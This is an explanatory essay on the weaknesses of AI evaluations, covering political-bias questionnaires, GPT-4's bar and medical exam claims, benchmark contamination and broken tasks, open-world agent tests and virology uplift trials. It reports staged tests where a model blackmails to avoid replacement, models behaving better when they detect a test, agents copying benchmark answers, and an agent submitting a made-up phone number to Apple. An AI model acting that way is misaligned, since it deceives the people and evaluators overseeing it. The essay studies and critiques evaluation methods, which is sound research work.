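Besides pointing out these faults, Narayanan and Kapoor hypothesized in the talk that a chatbot's political bias "is not a construct that exists independently of a population of users". They were concerned that chatbots might nudge people towards a view in open conversation, and whether that happens depends on what people ask as well as on the model.

Suppose a chatbot's answers lean two points to the left on taxes and one point to the right on the military. If 80% of users' political questions are about taxes and the rest are about the military, the average answer leans 1.4 points left. If the proportions are reversed, it leans 0.4 points right. The model is the same in both cases, so its overall bias depends on the mix of questions.

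The example also shows where the hypothesis could fail. If the answers leaned left on nearly every topic and in nearly every wording, the choice of users would change the size of the bias but not its direction. It would then be fair to call the model left-leaning without knowing much about who uses it. The later studies can test at least part of the hypothesis by checking whether the bias has the same direction across topics and wordings.

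If the hypothesis is right, no questionnaire can measure political bias, however well designed, and researchers have to observe real use. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that AI companies could publish transparency reports about how people use their chatbots, or researchers could build their own collections of real conversations. Both approaches have drawbacks that the slides don't cover. A company that reports on its own product has an interest in the result, and people who volunteer their conversations may not be typical users.

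Narayanan and Kapoor thought a mainstream chatbot should decline to give opinions on most political questions. They admitted that training it to do so could also make it refuse harmless questions. They also noted that users could tell ChatGPT to answer as a Republican or a Democrat, which would remove unwelcome opinions but might reinforce users' existing views.

### Later measurements

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave stronger evidence for the critique in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. They then tested ten models without forcing them to choose. GPT-4 never picked a single option, and GPT-3.5 did so once at most. In a sample of 100 responses from all ten models that didn't pick one, 63% argued both sides and only 6% refused outright.

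Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" a statement, more than doubled its distance from the centre on both scales. Such shifts were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. When the researchers asked for a blog post or a podcast contribution instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 reversed its position on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral, a small open model, on 23. Every reversal was from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests the multiple-choice format had encouraged the models to agree. These prompts still weren't fully realistic, because they told the model to take a clear stance.

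Both models still came out as left-wing and libertarian under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice question. The wording changed how far left they appeared but never put them on the right, which counts against the strong form of the talk's hypothesis. However, these models were from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues recommended making claims about particular settings rather than about a model's politics in general.

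Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, ran nearly 2,700 tests on four small open models to find out what affects the scores. Settings that control the randomness of the output made little difference, so the variation that Motoki and colleagues had worked to average out was probably a minor problem. Prompt wording and fine-tuning both made a large difference, but fine-tuning on politically neutral text shifted the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. A person's politics would not normally change after reading scientific summaries, so it is doubtful that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Evaluating Large Language Models* similarly reports that models' survey answers lack the statistical patterns found in human populations.

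Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to build a better instrument. They added statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and phrased each request in 30 ways. Some versions reversed the statement's politics. For left-wing statements, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed, and did the same for right-wing statements:

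Bias = (right-wing score − left-wing score) / 2

The bias score ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its left-wing score is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 40%, its right-wing score is −0.1, and its bias is −0.25. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and has a bias of zero, so a tendency to agree equally with both sides doesn't count as bias.

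Faulborn and colleagues analyzed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that the models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally leaned left. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and the measurements often changed with the prompt. The researchers discarded about a third of the responses because their software could not classify them confidently. If those were mostly vague or balanced, the remaining responses would overstate the lean.

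Much of the case for a left lean rests on agreement among many tests. Agreement among forced-choice questionnaires adds little, because they all share the fault of not reflecting normal use. Even the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, from a think tank that has published on left-wing bias in AI, acknowledges this fault, and it combines four different methods. Agreement between different kinds of test is worth more. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes IssueBench, which tests models with realistic requests for writing help and finds persistent biases that vary by issue.

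Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment supports the other half of the talk's argument. They had seven open models adopt 200,000 invented personas, and the models' positions on the Political Compass changed with the persona. Explicit right-wing, authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction. A chatbot that adapts to its user could therefore express different political views to different users, even if its default answers lean left.

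Another approach is to let users judge. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this and found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. This approach avoids questionnaires designed for people and measures something that matters in practice, but perceived slant also depends on who is judging. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Telling participants that it was biased against their party raised that belief among both groups, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

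Based on this later work, the default answers of many chatbots quite likely lean modestly left, though Motoki and colleagues' first study provided little evidence of this. The size of the lean varies too much with the topic, the wording and the user for a single figure to be very informative.

### Tests of a model's inclinations

Some risk evaluations have the same structure as the political tests. An evaluator stages a scenario, watches what the model does, and infers what it is inclined to do elsewhere. For example, the evaluator might give a model access to its company's email, tell it that the company plans to replace it, and see whether it tries to prevent the change. Researchers use the term *scheming* for pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Applying the talk's lessons to these staged tests is a later extension.

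Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a related criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They argued that researchers studying scheming have likewise relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to models too readily, and lacked a clear theory of what they were trying to measure.

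A useful comparison is a forced-choice test in which a model can only accept being replaced or blackmail someone. If it chooses blackmail, that is weak evidence of what it would do if it could also object to its managers. An evaluator can add that third option, reword the instructions, and remove the threat of replacement to see whether the model still resorts to blackmail. Fraser ran this kind of control by swapping the parties, which took one small edit to the prompt.

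The comparison has limits because the two kinds of test often have different purposes. A study of political bias usually aims to describe typical behaviour, so an unusual prompt is a serious flaw. A risk evaluation may only need to show that a model can behave dangerously under some conditions, so one well-documented case is enough. But it is misleading to present that case as evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, or of a lasting goal behind it.

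Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. A test that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator can show that the model did not recognise the scenario as a test. *The Current State from the POV of a Social Scientist* adds that manipulation often works through gradual nudging, which a tightly controlled test with prepared prompts can easily miss.

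Records of real conversations would help evaluators study gradual manipulation, as well as political bias. They are less useful for studying rare and severe behaviour, which may not appear in any conversation recorded so far. Evaluators still have to stage situations that might elicit it.

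## What did GPT-4's bar and medical exam scores show?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it revealed little about how it had built the model but emphasized the exams the model could pass. The best-known result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported a score of 298, well above the usual pass mark of 270, and said this was around "the top 10% of test takers". Microsoft and OpenAI also published a paper on GPT-4's performance on the USMLE, the American medical licensing exam.

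Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4 might have seen the questions before, and that even if it hadn't, exams written for people reveal little about a model. They did not examine a third problem, the group of people OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with.

### Old problems and new ones

The evidence of contamination came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. Horace He pointed out that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If the old and new problems had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old ones would have been about 1 in 185,000.

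Narayanan and Kapoor's own test makes it unlikely that the newer problems were simply harder. They gave GPT-4 easy problems from various dates in 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and it is hard to see why the competition would have become so much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it also produced a link to the right contest, although it had no internet access.

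This did not affect OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about the other exams, where they knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date.

OpenAI had checked those exams for contamination. It stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three stretches of 50 characters at random, and searched the training data for exact copies. If it found one, it dropped the question and recalculated the score. This method misses reworded questions. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words, so if a website had changed one word in every seven, almost any stretch would include a change and the search would find nothing. A model trained on the reworded question would still have a large advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested measuring how similar the texts are,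 but acknowledged that there is no objective threshold for too much similarity.

Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that the bar exam seemed fresh, because OpenAI had help with it from the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre, whereas it had used publicly available exams for most of its tests. They conceded too that GPT-4 was less likely to have memorised the medical paper's questions, which were behind a paywall.

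The first concession was probably too generous. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the bar exam in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, he used the same kind of material, official questions released by the exam's publisher and bought from a reseller. Such questions are less likely to be in the training data than free ones, but they aren't new. Narayanan and Kapoor said of the legal and medical exams that "we can't be sure", and that still seems right. The tests showed contamination for the coding problems, but it remained only a suspicion for the professional exams.

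### The comparison group

The bar exam has no official percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez found a similar claim in an early draft by the researchers who had run the test, which mentioned a chart from a recent sitting. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. However, most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups:

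| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. Among those who passed, Martínez puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile in his results but the 48th in his abstract. The lower figure seems right, since recalculating it from his average score, the pass mark and the 62nd percentile gives about 45.

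When Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original result. He had more doubts about the essay scores, because the graders were lawyers who had co-written the original paper, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide. If they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 48th percentile of July takers to the 31st. GPT-4 would still have passed, so the claim that it could pass the bar exam is much better supported than the claim that it beat nine out of ten people.

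GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez just asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he added worked examples and more detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half of the exam, a larger gap than between any two comparison groups in the table.

### What an exam can predict

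Correcting the percentile does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, which was about construct validity. Someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at mathematics in general, because the two abilities tend to go together in people. A pocket calculator can do the same calculation, but nobody would conclude that it could prove a theorem.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a bar exam score doesn't indicate the same abilities in a model as in a law student. A student can't memorise millions of documents and so has to learn to reason about unfamiliar cases, whereas a model has probably seen something close to almost any exam question and can answer with much shallower reasoning. The exam also tests subject knowledge, which is language models' main strength, more than practical skills, which are harder to test.

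Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that exams designed for people "tell us almost nothing" about LLMs. GPT-4's other results suggest that this is too strong. According to Martínez, GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for school students, no better than GPT-3.5. That result and its weaker essays on the bar exam were a useful warning to anyone who wanted to use GPT-4 for writing. The bar exam also separated the two models sharply, since GPT-3.5 scored at only about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers.

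Testing the claim directly would require giving many models both an exam and real legal or medical tasks, then checking whether the same models did well on both. Narayanan and Kapoor did not do this. They had good reason to say that nobody had shown that GPT-4's scores predict how well it would do professional work, but the claim that the scores contain almost no information is stronger.

Some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use other resources, such as an internet search. Scimex's *Medical decision-making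 not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people with a chatbot identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group.

By then, language models were getting nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But an exam question describes the patient's symptoms fully and in medical terms, while a worried person may leave out the most important symptom. The study therefore measured how well people and chatbots worked together, which is what matters if the public is going to use them. The study doesn't show how the same models would do with a doctor asking the questions, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

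Exams are only one source of weak tests. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They report that about half of the benchmarks tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition, and 38% reused existing benchmarks or exams. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. On a test with 100 questions, for example, a gap between scores of 84 and 80 could easily be chance. These figures describe how researchers built and reported the benchmarks, so they don't establish how many of the resulting conclusions were wrong.

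### Contamination since 2023

Coding tests have continued to provide the clearest evidence of contamination. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Developers commonly reported scores on it when they released new models, but OpenAI stopped in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

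One reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function to have a particular name that the task never mentioned. The 82 tasks made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

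The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the task didn't mention, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized details of each task, with up to 15 attempts. All three, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

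This is a much better check than searching for 50-character strings, and it doesn't require access to the training data. It still doesn't show how many points a model gained from memorization, because the model might have memorized a fix it could have produced anyway.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If both figures are right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from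 the projects' change histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

Copying an answer during a test inflates the score in the same way as contamination, though it isn't strictly contamination because the answer need not have been in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan's team came across two more examples while building a shared system for testing agents, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. In eight cases on a benchmark of web research tasks, an agent had found the official answer online.

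The other example was in TAU-bench, the airline customer service benchmark whose faulty tasks Kirgis and colleagues later examined. Its official code included a ready-made agent with a few worked examples in its prompt, some of which were questions from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they analysed the logs after paying for the runs, and they had to discard the results. They would not have found the leak by searching the models' training data more thoroughly, because it was in the prompt.

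### Open-world evaluations

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that researchers should study how well models do the real tasks of a profession, and that such studies should be more qualitative than quantitative at first. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) turn this into a method in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. An *open-world evaluation* gives an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting. People can step in when the agent gets stuck, and researchers read the logs instead of relying on an average score.

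Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. Any task defined precisely enough to mark automatically can also be trained for, so a model may do well on a benchmark but not on messier work. An agent may also fail a task because it can't pass a website's check for human users, which has little to do with the skill being tested.

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the submission process than the programming. The agent wrote the app, published a privacy policy, filled out Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

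The experiment cost about $1,000. Making and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and most of the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also gave Apple a made-up phone number, which the researchers noticed only when they later reviewed the logs. The finished app had a sound switch that didn't work.

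Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple a month before publishing, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. One success justifies that warning, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed or whether another model would do better, and the researchers acknowledge both limits. They also accept that human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself, and that nobody can repeat the experiment under exactly the same conditions. The method lacks statistical comparisons, as did most of the 445 benchmarks, but its task resembles real work much more closely.

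Other open-world evaluations had mixed results on professional work in early 2026. Kapoor and colleagues describe one in which Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In another, a researcher at Epoch AI had agents try three tasks from his own job, including writing an article, and the agents struggled with formatting and made things up. Agents were doing far more than answering exam questions, but their success still depended heavily on the task.

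### Virology tests and laboratory work

The gap between performance on exams and performance at work also matters for risk evaluations, although the talk did not make this connection. One concern is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Testers often start with knowledge questions, which are cheap and quick to mark, and the models do very well on them.

A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the top score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as experts. The ability has since spread to models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 52% for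 its open model, more than twice the experts' score.

An *uplift study* tests the concern more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran one in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

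Laboratory work produced a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

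That is weak evidence that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and at almost every intermediate step, more of them got that far. Pooling the results after the trial, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hurt performance somewhat or helped it substantially.

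Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't always recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Like the medical study, the trial shows that a model's test score can be a poor guide to how much it helps an untrained person.

The virology test is still useful for ruling out danger. If a model can't answer the questions even with good prompts and tools, it probably can't give a novice much expert help. Once a model passes, the test no longer rules out danger, and evaluators need slower and more expensive studies of what people can do with the model. Contamination also has different implications here, because a model that has memorised a dangerous procedure could still pass it on, while a lawyer who has only memorised old exam answers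 may be little use to a client.

The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old. Most came out before the trial began in June 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. The trial is weak evidence that the models of December 2026 are safe, and those models' high virology scores don't establish how much they would help a novice in a laboratory.
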